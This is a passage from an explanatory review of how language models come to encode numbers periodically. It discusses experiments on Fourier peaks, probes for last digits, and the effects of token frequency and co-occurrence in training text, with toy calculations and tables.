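Later experiments come closer to the missing comparison. Kadlčík and colleagues found four numbers whose embeddings in Llama 3 1B didn't fit the wave pattern of the others: 0, 4, 977 and 999. They adjusted only these four embeddings until their probe could identify the numbers from them. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The effect is modest, and the pattern includes waves of many periods, but the rest of the model was unchanged.

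Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, tested specific parts of the number representation by fine-tuning unfinished checkpoints of OLMo 2 on 1,500 two-digit additions. During fine-tuning, a second objective pulled the hidden states of the numbers 10 to 99 towards a chosen arrangement. The main arrangement was a helix that combines a straight line for size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy on new additions compared with fine-tuning without the second objective. The token counts show how much text each checkpoint had been trained on.

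| Arrangement | 1B model, 42 billion tokens | 7B model, 42 billion tokens | 7B model, 84 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full helix | +29.5 | +10.8 | +9.9 |
| Separable remainders and tens digits, no fixed shape | +7.3 | +4.1 | +4.2 |
| Size only (line and period 100) | −1.5 | −3.5 | −3.7 |
| Helix with peaks but no separable remainders | −2.4 | −5.4 | −7.7 |

The size-only arrangement did not help, so the gain from the helix depends on its short periods. The peaks alone were not enough either. The last arrangement kept them but added so much noise to the short-period coordinates that a linear classifier could no longer separate the remainders. The noise itself may have done some harm, so the negative numbers are not evidence that peaks are a disadvantage.

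Fu and colleagues found a similar difference when they fine-tuned two of their pretrained models on six-digit and nine-digit addition. Both models had the peaks, but only one had separable residue classes, because the other was trained on text with every number replaced by a random draw. The model with separable classes learned addition markedly faster. Since the two models differed in all their layers, the benefit can't be attributed to the embeddings from this comparison alone. Still, taken together, the three experiments suggest that readable remainders likely account for part of the improvement in Zhou and colleagues' transplant.

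### Before a model can add

Hong and colleagues also compared when number representations and abilities appear during pretraining. They gave eleven checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B short prompts such as "The number 47". They then tried to recover the number's coordinates on the helix from the last token's hidden state, using a linear function. They tested ability by asking the model what comes a given number of steps after an item, with three solved examples in the prompt.

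For several kinds of items, including numbers, the geometry reached half its final level after 4 to 21 billion tokens of text. The ability to step through numbers and number words reached half its final level only after 84 to 210 billion tokens, and the same ability for ordinals, months and hours took 630 billion to 3.9 trillion. Numbers therefore had much of their final geometry after at most a quarter of the text needed for the ability.

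"Geometry" has a broad meaning here, however. Five of the helix's eight coordinates describe periods 2, 5 and 10, while the other three, the line and the circle of period 100, describe size. The published timing combines all eight, so it doesn't show when the last digit became readable. A linear function can also recover coordinates that contribute little to the overall arrangement of the vectors. Hong and colleagues report that, across their 36 kinds of concepts, coordinates of a wrong shape were often almost as easy to recover as those of the expected shape.

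They also used a stricter measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which ranges from 0 to 1. It takes the matrix of similarities between all pairs of numbers in the model, multiplies it entry by entry with the same matrix for the target, adds up the products, and divides the total by the norms of the two matrices. A high score means that the vectors themselves have the target's shape. Without the second objective, OLMo 2 7B checkpoints from 9 to 84 billion tokens scored between 0.69 and 0.74 against the helix in a middle layer. The finished model scored only about 0.76.

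Size alone could explain most of these scores, so they don't establish that a nearly complete helix exists after 9 billion tokens. When the CKA formula is applied to the numbers 10 to 99, the line and the circle of period 100, without any shorter period, score about 0.69 against the full helix. An early checkpoint could therefore score in the observed range even if its hidden states contain little information about last digits.

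Fu and colleagues tracked the Fourier power at periods 2, 5 and 10, along with linear probe accuracy, while training their transformer on roughly 10 billion tokens. Both rose smoothly from the start, and by the end the last digit could be read with the probes.

Fu and colleagues considered their model too small and too briefly trained for general mathematics and did not test whether it could add. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that it probably could not. OLMo 2 7B, which has twenty times as many parameters, solved only 5.3% of new two-digit additions after a similar amount of text (9 billion tokens), even with fine-tuning on 1,500 examples. The figure rose to 18.0% at 42 billion tokens and 56.6% at 84 billion. Fu and colleagues' model therefore almost certainly had readable last digits before it could add. This comparison is better evidence for early periodicity than the OLMo 2 timing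 alone, because it includes a direct test of remainders.

Fu and colleagues contrast the smooth curves with grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later, often suddenly, starts to solve new ones. But in the best-known case, a network trained on modular addition, Nanda and colleagues found that the periodic structure grew gradually while accuracy on new problems was still poor, so the sudden change was mostly in performance. We also can't tell from smooth growth what drives it, because accuracy also rose smoothly when Fu and colleagues trained transformers on nine-digit addition alone.

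Periodic number embeddings could form before a model can do arithmetic and still come partly from sums in the training text. A sum changes the model's parameters from the first time the model trains on it, long before the model can answer such questions correctly.

### Text that contains sums

Studies of arithmetic usually assume that pretrained models have seen sums. *Nothing from Something* (2026), a study of whether a language model can discover zero, assumes this of Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia 1B. The researchers therefore wrote their arithmetic problems with new tokens for the digits and symbols, and gave these tokens random embeddings with the same mean and spread as the existing embeddings.

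Measuring how many arithmetic problems a model has seen is hard. For 23 × 18 = 414, the method in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) counts how often 23 and 18, or 23 and 414, occur within a fixed distance of each other in the pretraining text. Numbers can also occur together outside equations, so these counts give an upper limit on the number of equations written in digits.

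Pretraining probably helps models learn arithmetic partly by giving them something more general than memorized sums. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021), pretrained T5 models needed about a tenth as many examples as models trained from scratch to learn to add 60-digit numbers. Pretraining also helped with addition in base 3 and base 19, which rarely appears in ordinary text. The experiment doesn't show whether number embeddings cause this benefit.

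Older word vectors offer a more direct test, because the methods that produce them can't do addition. GloVe counts how often each pair of words occurs close together and fits vectors whose dot products match the logarithms of those counts. The text "2 + 3 = 5" adds to the counts for 2 with 5 and for 3 with 5, but GloVe can't represent that 2 and 3 together give 5. Yet its number vectors have the same peaks that Fu and colleagues found in language models.

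The same peaks appear in FastText, but it is a weaker example because its standard method builds a word's vector partly from the character sequences in the word. The vectors for 147 and 247 can therefore share a component for the ending "47", so their similarity may come from spelling. GloVe treats each numeral as a separate word and does not use its digits.

Peaks can form in a model that never computes sums, as they do in GloVe, although GloVe's training text did contain some sums. The GloVe result also doesn't establish whether the remainders are readable. Last digits were much less readable in word2vec and PPMI, two methods comparable to GloVe, than in Fu and colleagues' transformer, but the transformer's advantage could in principle depend on sums in its training text.

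In small models, training on ordinary text can leave number embeddings without usable values. Hong and colleagues trained 53-million-parameter models on web text mixed with addition problems, but left some three-digit numbers out of the problems, so the models saw those numbers only in web text. The models solved at most about 11% of additions containing a left-out number between 700 and 999, even with four times the usual amount of training text. When a second training objective kept the embeddings of the left-out numbers on the helix, accuracy reached 99%. The longest of these runs used 1.2 billion tokens, about an eighth of what Fu and colleagues used, so more text might have closed part of the gap.

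Fu and colleagues trained a transformer in which no number token could interact with another, so it could not learn any equation between numbers. A number's last digit could still be read from the model with a kappa of 45.0%. This is the best evidence that a model can learn readable remainders without learning sums.

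## What number frequencies alone contribute

Token frequency, the number of times a token occurs in the training text, is the simplest candidate source of periodic embeddings because a model can learn it without relating the token to any other. It is a serious candidate because people prefer round numbers, so the counts rise and fall with periods of 10, 5 and 2.

### Why some numbers are common

Woodin, Winter and colleagues analysed 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus for *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (2023). The corpus contains about 100 million words of British speech and writing from the late twentieth century. Their counts, which combine numerals and number words, show that round numbers occur far more often than neighbouring numbers.

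| Just below | Round number | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| 99: 881 | 100: 14,819 | 101: 429 |
| 999: 182 | 1,000: 6,975 | 1,001: 54 |
| 999,999: 13 | 1,000,000: 4,778 | 1,000,001: 9 |

Small numbers are even more common. The number 1 accounts for 18.1% of all whole numbers in the corpus, 2 for 10.8% and 3 for 5.9%. People meet small groups more often than large ones, and they choose units that keep numbers small, such as ten minutes instead of 600 seconds. They round when they don't know the exact number, when it doesn't matter, or when precision would seem pedantic. A writer can use "100" for 103 people, but not the reverse.

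Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, found the same pattern in Google Books for the number words from 1 to 99 in six languages. Multiples of ten were at least ten times as frequent as their neighbours. Part of the reason is that people use round numbers to approximate. Relative to other numbers, multiples of 5 were about 1.5 times as common after "about" as after "exactly". In five of the six languages, numbers such as 21 and 31 were rarer than 23 and 33, presumably because people often round them to 20 and 30.

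The researchers then modelled the logarithm of a number's frequency as a decline with the number's size plus a fixed bonus for each divisor. The bonus was largest for multiples of 10 (1.13), followed by 5 (0.40), 3 (0.13) and 2 (0.12), while multiples of 7 had none. Pajot and colleagues attribute the bonuses for 2 and 3 to how easily people build numbers from small factors, though they can't rule out practical causes, such as eggs being sold in boxes of 6 and 12.

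Numbers that name years are unusually frequent. Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira's *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web* found that the number 2004 appeared on 3.03 billion of the 8.06 billion pages that Google covered in December 2004, while 1000 appeared on only 154 million. In the British corpus, the ten numbers that most exceeded the frequency expected from their size and roundness were the years 1984 to 1993. *Numbers in Context* classified 3,600 examples from American English by hand and found that years dominate among numbers between 1,000 and 10,000. Product numbers such as 747, postal codes and telephone prefixes add smaller irregularities.

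Tokenization changes where these clusters appear. Llama 3's tokenizer splits 1994 into 199 and 4, so years from the 1990s raise the count of the token 199. It splits a price of 4.99 into 4, a decimal point and 99, which raises the count of 99. Token counts therefore differ from counts of complete numbers, although both reflect the preference for round numbers.

### How round numbers produce the peaks

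A toy model with invented counts shows how this preference leads to particular periods. Every number from 0 to 99 starts with a count of 1. Multiples of 10 get an extra 1, multiples of 5 get an extra 0.5 and even numbers get an extra 0.2. The count is then 2.7 for 30, 1.5 for 35, 1.2 for 36 and 1 for 37.

The Fourier sum of these counts has four parts. The constant 1 contributes only at k = 0. The ten multiples of 10 contribute 10 × 1 = 10 wherever k is a multiple of 10, and their terms cancel at all other frequencies. The twenty multiples of 5 contribute 20 × 0.5 = 10 wherever k is a multiple of 20, and the fifty even numbers contribute 50 × 0.2 = 10 at k = 50. With the 1/√N normalization, the power is the squared total divided by 100.

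| k | Period | Multiples of 10 | Multiples of 5 | Even numbers | Total | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 30 | 3⅓ | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 40 | 2½ | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 50 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 4 |

The power is zero at all other k from 1 to 49. This model includes no preference for numbers in steps of 2½ or 3⅓, but the bonus for multiples of 10 has equal power at all five periods, as does the earlier feature for numbers ending in 7. Even the peak at period 2 therefore doesn't require a general preference for even numbers.

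The model also explains why period 3 is missing from the usual list, even though Pajot and colleagues found about the same bonus for multiples of 3 as for even numbers. Multiples of 10 are all even, so they strengthen the peak at period 2, but they are spread evenly across the three possible remainders after division by 3, so they add nothing at period 3. If the toy model runs from 0 to 89 and multiples of 3 also get a bonus of 0.2, the power is 3.6 at period 2 and 0.4 at period 3.

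The toy model makes parity easier to read from the counts than it is with real counts. In the model, a single threshold at 1.1 classifies 90 of the 100 numbers correctly and fails only on the odd multiples of 5. Real counts also decline steeply as numbers get larger. In the British corpus, 3 occurs 98,035 times, more than six times as often as 100, so a high count can mean that a number is round or just that it is small. This decline spreads the counts within every residue class over a range far larger than the bonus for even numbers.

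### Real counts and randomly redrawn numbers

As this reasoning predicts, the raw token counts that Fu and colleagues tested have peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, but remainders cannot be read from the counts. No model was involved, so the peaks come from the text alone.

To test whether a trained model picks up this pattern, Fu and colleagues ran an experiment called Unigram Replace. They replaced every number token in the training text with an independent random draw from the overall distribution of number tokens. For example, a sentence about a bus with 40 seats might now say it has 3 or 512. This roughly preserves how often each number appears, but the nearby words and numbers no longer give any information about which number will appear. The researchers then trained a transformer on this text with the same architecture, optimizer and amount of data as their original model.

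With only frequency left to distinguish one number from another, the model's number embeddings had almost the same Fourier spectrum as the original model's, with the same peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Yet linear probes for remainders fell to chance, although they could read last digits in the original model. This is strong evidence that, in a transformer of this kind, uneven number frequencies are enough to produce the peaks but not to make remainders readable.

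### How frequency enters an embedding

The clearest route runs through the model's predictions. To score a possible next token n, a language model takes the dot product of its last hidden state h with an output vector for n. All of Fu and colleagues' main architectures use one table for both purposes, so this output vector is also the input embedding v(n). The model's probabilities for two numbers m and n are then related by

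h · v(m) − h · v(n) = ln(p_m / p_n)

In the redrawn text, the context says nothing about which number comes next, so the best prediction uses the overall frequencies for p_m and p_n everywhere. With the counts from the British corpus, 100 would have to score ln(14,819/429) ≈ 3.5 higher than 101 in every context. The simplest embeddings that achieve this have the form

v(n) = a + ln(p_n) · u

Here a is the same for all numbers, and u is a direction with h · u = 1 for every hidden state h that precedes a number. Apart from a constant, every coordinate of v(n) is then a rescaled copy of the logarithmic counts, and the spectrum of the embeddings is the spectrum of those logarithms multiplied by |u|². Pajot and colleagues' regression models logarithmic counts as a decline plus bonuses for divisibility, which is the toy model with the decline added back.

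This also explains why the probes failed. Frequency is a single quantity, so it can only place the numbers along a line, and their order mixes the residue classes.

How often a number occurs can also affect the length of its embedding. Training changes a number's input vector only when the number occurs, so a rare number's vector may stay closer to its random starting value. If the input and output embeddings share a table, predictions also change the vectors, so the net effect on length is hard to predict. But differences in length don't produce peaks by themselves. If the vectors pointed in random directions, their contributions to the Fourier sum would have no systematic pattern, and the expected power would be the same at all Fourier frequencies, even if round numbers had much longer vectors. A peak requires the embeddings to share a direction along which round numbers have larger or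 smaller components than their neighbours.

Wennberg and Henter (2024), in *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in ALBERT, an older family of language models. They plotted the embeddings of the numbers up to 100 along the two directions of greatest variation. Round numbers lay closer to the middle of the plot, as did 25, 75 and numbers with many factors of 2. They suggest that frequency may be the cause, but they did not compare the positions with how often each number occurs. An embedding near the middle of the plot also isn't necessarily a short vector, because the plot leaves out all other directions and is centered on the average embedding rather than on zero.

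The LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained is probably the best example of a model whose number embeddings contain little besides frequency. The spectrum of its embeddings closely resembles that of the raw counts, so they infer that the model learned hardly anything else about individual numbers. The resemblance alone would be weak evidence, but together with probe scores near zero it makes the inference plausible. The LSTM was trained on ordinary text, so it could use the contexts of the numbers, which are unavailable in Unigram Replace.

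Many larger models, including Llama-3-8B, have separate input and output tables. In those models, learning to predict common numbers more often directly affects only the output table, so the Unigram Replace result may not hold as strongly for their input embeddings.

Frequency can also affect parts of the model other than the embeddings. *Benford's Curse* found that digits in OLMo 2's training text follow Benford's law, in which small leading digits are the most common. It then tested six models on problems whose correct answers contained each digit equally often. The models produced too many small digits, and the bias arose mainly in the feed-forward layers near the end of the network. Disabling a small group of neurons there partly corrected it.

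### The decline in counts and the number line

Larger numbers occur less often in text, and this decline is gradual, so it would appear at long periods in a spectrum. Several studies connect it with the closer spacing of larger numbers in models' representations. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found this compression in hidden states, and Wennberg and Henter saw it in ALBERT's embeddings.

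*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) counted 6.05 million mentions of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents. The count for a number n fell roughly as 1/n^0.77. In the layers of Llama-3-8B where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83–88% of the variance in distances between hidden states, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14–32%. This fits the theory of efficient coding, which holds that a system with limited capacity should represent common inputs more finely than rare ones. When counts fall roughly as 1/n, the best scale under this theory is approximately logarithmic.

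Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues compared four training corpora and nine models trained on them in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*. Where the number counts declined less steeply, the models' number line was less compressed. This is better evidence that the decline causes the compression than a single set of counts, but it is still a correlation across only four corpora, which also differ in many other ways.

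None of this is evidence about the short periods. Cacioli tested 26 numbers, and all of those above 15 were multiples of 10, so a pattern in the last digit could hardly have appeared.

The same hidden states also show that frequency is hard to isolate in natural text. In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026), the hidden states of common numbers varied more across five carrier sentences than those of rare numbers, with a rank correlation of about 0.84 between frequency and spread. Cacioli suggests that common numbers occur in more varied contexts. If so, a correlation between frequency and an embedding could reflect the contexts as much as the count, and separating the two requires an intervention such as Unigram Replace.

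### Are the peaks an artefact?

If number frequencies alone can produce the peaks, then peaks in a spectrum may only reflect people's rounding habits, and they are not enough to establish how a model represents numbers. This does not show, however, that the peaks in trained models are unrelated to how those models represent numbers.

Number frequencies can produce the peaks, but they need not be the only cause. In Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network, all the numbers were about equally common, but the embeddings still had sharp peaks. PPMI, one of the word-vector methods Fu and colleagues tested, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance, given their separate frequencies. This removes most of the direct influence of frequency, but the vectors still have clear peaks. Some influence could remain, because rare numbers have fewer recorded neighbours.

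Numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 7 are about equally common, so frequency barely distinguishes them. Last digits can still be read from the original transformer's embeddings, so the embeddings must contain other information that separates the class means. This information can add to the same peaks that frequency alone would produce.

Larger models' number representations are even less like a record of counts. Remainders after division by 7 are readable in DeepSeek-V3, although Pajot and colleagues found no preference for multiples of 7. Zhou, Fu and colleagues, who propose fixed number embeddings built from waves in *FoNE*, state that learned number embeddings "primarily reflect their frequency". That describes the LSTM and the Unigram Replace model well. In pretrained models, it could be true only of the part of the variation that frequency explains, because Kadlčík and colleagues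 recovered exact values from the embeddings, and numbers such as 346 and 347 differ little in frequency.

Researchers don't yet know how much of the peaks in an ordinary model comes from number frequency. Fu and colleagues' changes to the training text all preserved the overall frequencies of the numbers, so they don't test whether the peaks would remain if those frequencies were equal. Testing this would require training text in which every number is equally common but still appears in fitting contexts. If the peaks remained at full height, uneven frequencies would be sufficient to produce peaks but not necessary for them in ordinary models.

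## What the surrounding text adds

The numbers 343 and 347 appear about equally often, so a model whose embeddings separate last digits must have learned most of the difference from co-occurrence, meaning which tokens appear near which others. A number can co-occur with particular words or with particular other numbers, and the context available to the model can range from the adjacent token to several paragraphs. Fu and colleagues restricted word co-occurrence, number co-occurrence and context length in turn, and measured how well a probe could still predict the last digit.

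### Words, other numbers and breadth of context

The words next to a number depend on what the number is for. People write "350 visitors" for a count and "page 347" for a place in a book. In the sample that *Numbers in Context* classified, multiples of 5 made up 71.7% of counts and 80.0% of measurements, but 31.1% of unmarked ordinals (mostly years) and 23.3% of identifiers such as postal codes. The researchers set minimum shares of round and unround numbers for the sample, so these percentages don't describe English as a whole, but the differences are large enough to make "visitors" or "page" a useful clue to whether a number is round.

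Some neighbouring tokens depend on the last digit. English has 21st, 31st and 41st, but 22nd, 23rd and 24th. Llama 3's tokenizer separates the digits from the letters, so in ordinals the token "st" follows numbers ending in 1, except those ending in 11. Ordinals, including words such as "sixth", made up 13.4% of the 9.4 million numbers that the same researchers extracted from a corpus of American English.

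Numbers also appear near other numbers. A price cut from 299 to 199 puts two numbers with the same last digit close together, and a page range such as 346–347 does the same for two consecutive numbers. Approximate expressions such as "twenty or thirty people" follow a rule that the linguists Pollmann and Jansen proposed in 1996. *Round and Sharp Numbers* (Shawcross, 2022) summarizes the rule as requiring at least one of the two numbers to be round, meaning a whole number from 1 to 20 or a multiple of 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The rule therefore excludes "23 or 33 people", although those numbers are also ten apart.

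A model needs a longer context to use clues that are further from the number. In "now only 299", the adjacent words suggest a price, but an earlier sentence may show that the text is a list of sale offers, where many prices end in 9.

### Removing one signal at a time

Fu and colleagues used the same transformer architecture, Muon optimizer and amount of text throughout these experiments. The sentence "The bus has 40 seats, leaves at 9 and costs 3 euros" illustrates what each change does.

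Swap Numbers breaks the link between numbers and words. It keeps the words in place and replaces the numbers, in order, with a run of consecutive number tokens from elsewhere in the corpus. If the run comes from a recipe, the bus might have 350 seats, leave at 25 and cost 12 euros. The new numbers still form a realistic sequence, but "seats" no longer gives information about the number before it.

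The Isolate-k condition limits how many numbers the model can use together, without changing the text. It divides each training sequence into segments with at most k number tokens and prevents the model from using information from one segment in another. With k = 1, the boundaries fall midway between neighbouring numbers, so 40, 9 and 3 are in separate segments. Position numbering restarts at each boundary, and training skips predictions that cross one.

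The third change, Context Length, cuts the usual sequences of 1,024 tokens into independent windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens. In a window of two, the model can only learn to predict the second token from the first.

| Training condition | What it removes | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | contact between numbers in different segments | 77.2% |
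| Windows of 64 tokens | distant context | 72.0% |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | most contact between numbers | 53.0% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | all but a short phrase | 51.7% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | all but a few neighbouring tokens | 47.4% |
| At most 1 number per segment | all contact between numbers | 45.0% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | all but one adjacent token | 40.6% |
| Swap Numbers | the link between numbers and words | 28.8% |

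The Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained in every condition, but readability changed greatly. The peaks also remained in Unigram Replace, which preserved only number frequencies.

The model's input never includes a complete sum in digits with one number per segment, or with windows of two or four tokens, since even 2 + 3 = 5 takes at least five tokens. Last digits remain partly readable in all three conditions, and the kappa for parity is still 85.9% with one number per segment.

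Much of this information is very local. A single adjacent token is enough to reach almost half the original kappa. Windows of two tokens also score higher than word2vec and PPMI, which both stayed below 30% on the same text. Those methods also learn from pairs of words, but they usually count all words within some distance and ignore order, which mixes the "st" in "21st" with less informative words nearby. This may explain part of the gap, although the methods also differ from the transformer in how they turn pairs into vectors.

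The scores don't separate the effects of words, other numbers and the amount of context. A segment with only one number is usually much shorter than the original sequence, so Isolate-k removes distant words as well as other numbers. Part of the rise from 45.0% to 77.2% could therefore come from longer text rather than from numbers appearing together. A cleaner test would keep the full context and hide only the other numbers.

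Swap Numbers probably also breaks up numbers that span more than one token. A year such as 1994 takes two tokens, and a run of tokens from another document could replace them with the end of one number and the start of another. The score of 28.8% may therefore underestimate what number sequences contribute by themselves.

For the original text, the probe scores 34.9% on remainders after division by 4, which depend on the last two digits. Parity alone would give almost the same score, because it narrows the remainder to two options and a guess between them is right half the time, for a kappa of 33%. Scores for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 are close to chance in all these conditions. For a model of this size, then, the surrounding text mainly helps to identify the last digit.

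### How co-occurrence can create circles

These experiments show which text matters but not how co-occurrence produces waves. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of this step in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They observed that how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January appears with February about as often as November appears with December, after correcting for how common each month is.

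The theory describes co-occurrence with a table M that has one row and one column per word:

M(i, j) = (P_ij − P_i · P_j) / (½ · (P_ij + P_i · P_j))

Here P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. The entry is zero if the words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and positive if they occur together more often. PPMI uses a similar comparison. Earlier work had shown that methods like word2vec approximately learn the strongest eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of values, one per word, and multiplying it by M only rescales it. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Each embedding coordinate is an eigenvector times the square root of its eigenvalue.

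To find the eigenvectors for months, number them from 0 to 11 and suppose that M(i, j) = C(d), where d is the distance from month i to month j around the year. Then take a wave that completes k cycles per year and has the value cos(2πkj/12) at month j. Multiplying row i of the table by this wave gives

Σ C(d) · cos(2πk(i + d)/12), summed over d = −5, …, 6.

The identity cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b splits each term into two parts. Since C(d) = C(−d), the sine parts for d and −d cancel, and those for d = 0 and d = 6 are zero. What remains is

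λ_k · cos(2πki/12), with λ_k = Σ C(d) · cos(2πkd/12).

This is the original wave multiplied by λ_k, so the wave is an eigenvector. The corresponding sine wave has the same eigenvalue, except when k = 6, where it is zero for every month. Together, the two waves for k = 1 place month i at an angle of 30° × i, so the months form a circle in calendar order.

The shape of C determines which waves are strong. For example, suppose C(0) = 1 and C halves with each additional month of distance.

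| Cycles per year, k | Period in months | Eigenvalue λ_k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.33 |

The yearly wave is the strongest, and the eigenvalues fall as the periods get shorter. Real text gives a similar order. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, computed M for the months from 17 million words of Wikipedia. The two yearly waves had eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59, and the two half-yearly waves 0.88 and 0.76. The theory requires equal eigenvalues within each pair, so the symmetry is only approximate, but the average co-occurrence at each distance still explained 87% of the variation in the table.

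### Circles without direct co-occurrence

Karkada and colleagues also tested whether the circle requires months to appear together. They edited the co-occurrence table, which covered 25,000 words from English Wikipedia, although they describe the test as removing all sentences that contain two months. They set each month-to-month entry to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, and left the entries between months and other words unchanged. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the correct order. The test left out May because the word has another meaning.

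This happens because the use of many other words varies with the time of year. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and the reverse is true of "beach". December and January can get similar embeddings because they appear near the same words, even if they never appear together. The edit changed only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, too few to remove a pattern shared by many words. The embeddings had far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had words, so they kept the strong shared pattern and could not reproduce each edited entry exactly.

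In a smaller test with only the months and ten seasonal words, the circle again remained after the edit. It disappeared when Karkada and colleagues replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", whose use hardly varies with the season.

Isolate-1, which allows one number per segment, is a close counterpart for numbers. Two number tokens never interact, but their embeddings can still become similar because they share neighbouring words. For example, 21, 31 and 41 all precede "st", much as December and January both occur near "ski". The effect is less robust for numbers, with kappa falling from 85.4% to 45.0%, whereas the circle of months is almost unaffected.

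### Why numbers need more than distance

The theory for months doesn't directly explain why number representations have periods of 2, 5 and 10. The calendar repeats every twelve months, so any dependence on distance within the year also repeats, but numbers continue along a line. If their co-occurrence simply declined with distance, the strongest waves would have long periods and would mostly represent the size of the number.

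Karkada and colleagues found that, in real text, the co-occurrence of the years from 1700 to 2020 falls smoothly as the time between them grows. The leading coordinates of the years' word embeddings vary slowly across that range. In Gemma 2, by contrast, years with the same last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar hidden states. Karkada and colleagues attribute this similarity to the tokenizer, which gives each digit its own token.

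Any explanation of the short periods in whole-number tokens therefore needs co-occurrence that depends on more than distance. This is an inference from the theory, and neither Karkada and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues measured the co-occurrence table for numbers in a way that tests it.

A toy calculation illustrates the effect of such a dependence. The numbers 0 to 99 lie on a ring, so the formula for months still applies. The table entry for each pair of numbers is C(d) = 0.9^d, where d is the shorter distance around the ring, plus 0.1 if they share a last digit. If the embeddings reproduce the table exactly, each eigenvalue λ_k equals the Fourier power at frequency k.

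| k | Period | Power with distance alone | Power with the bonus for a shared last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 14.09 | 14.09 |
| 9 | 11.1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| 11 | 9.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

With distance alone, the power declines smoothly through period 10. The bonus adds power only where k is a multiple of 10, like the extra counts for multiples of 10 in the toy model of frequencies. It adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 at each of these values of k, which creates the peaks at periods 10, 5 and 2.

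In this idealized ring, a probe could read the last digit even without the bonus, because a weak wave of period 10 is present and nothing obscures it. Real embeddings have less room. In Fu and colleagues' models, about 128,000 tokens share 1,024 dimensions, so the embeddings probably lose weak patterns and keep stronger ones.

Roundness could create the same peaks with much less information about last digits. Replacing the previous bonus with a bonus of 1 in the entry for every pair of multiples of 10 leaves the power at every frequency unchanged. But this bonus only separates numbers that end in 0 from all others, so it doesn't distinguish 43 from 47.

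Roundness can explain only part of these kappas. If embeddings represented only whether a number is divisible by 2, 5 or 10, the last digits would fall into four groups: 0, 5, the other even digits and the other odd digits. A probe can choose only one digit per group, so it would identify at most four of the ten last digits, for a kappa of 33%. The transformer reached 45.0% with one number per segment and 85.4% on the original text, so it must have learned distinctions within these groups.

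Ordinal suffixes could help a model distinguish some final digits. They separate 1, 2 and 3 from the other digits, except in numbers ending in 11, 12 or 13. Combined with divisibility by 2 and 5, they would leave seven groups and raise the maximum score to about 67%. Digits such as 7 and 9 would still share a group, so even perfect knowledge of suffixes could not account for the full score. Training a model on text without suffixes would test whether the score depends on them.

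### The same text in different models

A model's architecture also affects whether it turns co-occurrence into readable remainders. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer, Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and an LSTM on the same text, and all but the LSTM learned last digits. Of these models, only the transformer has a position encoding, so readable remainders do not require one.

The LSTM also differs from the other models in size and training. It has 101 million parameters outside the embedding table, compared with 185 to 189 million for the others, and it is the only one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But residual connections alone made its last digits partly readable, so these differences can't fully explain the failure.

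One possible reason is that residual connections give word pairs a direct route into the predictions. They carry the embedding of the current token m past the layers and add it to the last hidden state. The score for a possible next token n is the dot product of that state with v(n), so it then includes

v(m) · v(n),

apart from any rescaling. Training can increase this product whenever n often follows m, which resembles how word2vec learns. In the original LSTM, the same information has to pass through every layer. This would explain why even the four-layer version failed, but Fu and colleagues did not test the mechanism.

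The optimizer has a smaller effect. Switching from AdamW to Muon made last digits easier to read in the transformer and Gated DeltaNet, but slightly harder in Mamba-2. Muon trained the weight matrices in the layers, while AdamW still trained the embeddings at the same learning rate. The switch must therefore have affected the embeddings indirectly, through what the layers learned.

The learning rate for those matrices was also ten times higher with Muon. Learning rates for the two optimizers aren't directly comparable, so it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from Muon itself and how much from its settings. Fu and colleagues altered the text only for the transformer trained with Muon, so it is unclear whether Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet learn last digits from the same mixture of words, numbers and wider context.

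## Three-digit chunks and addition modulo 1000

A model can learn last digits from ordinary text without seeing any sums, but it can also learn them from addition. Fu and colleagues argue that learning them from addition depends on the tokenizer. When a model adds long numbers chunk by chunk, each chunk starts again at 0 after 999, which makes remainders useful in a way that adding whole numbers does not.

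### The same sum with two tokenizers

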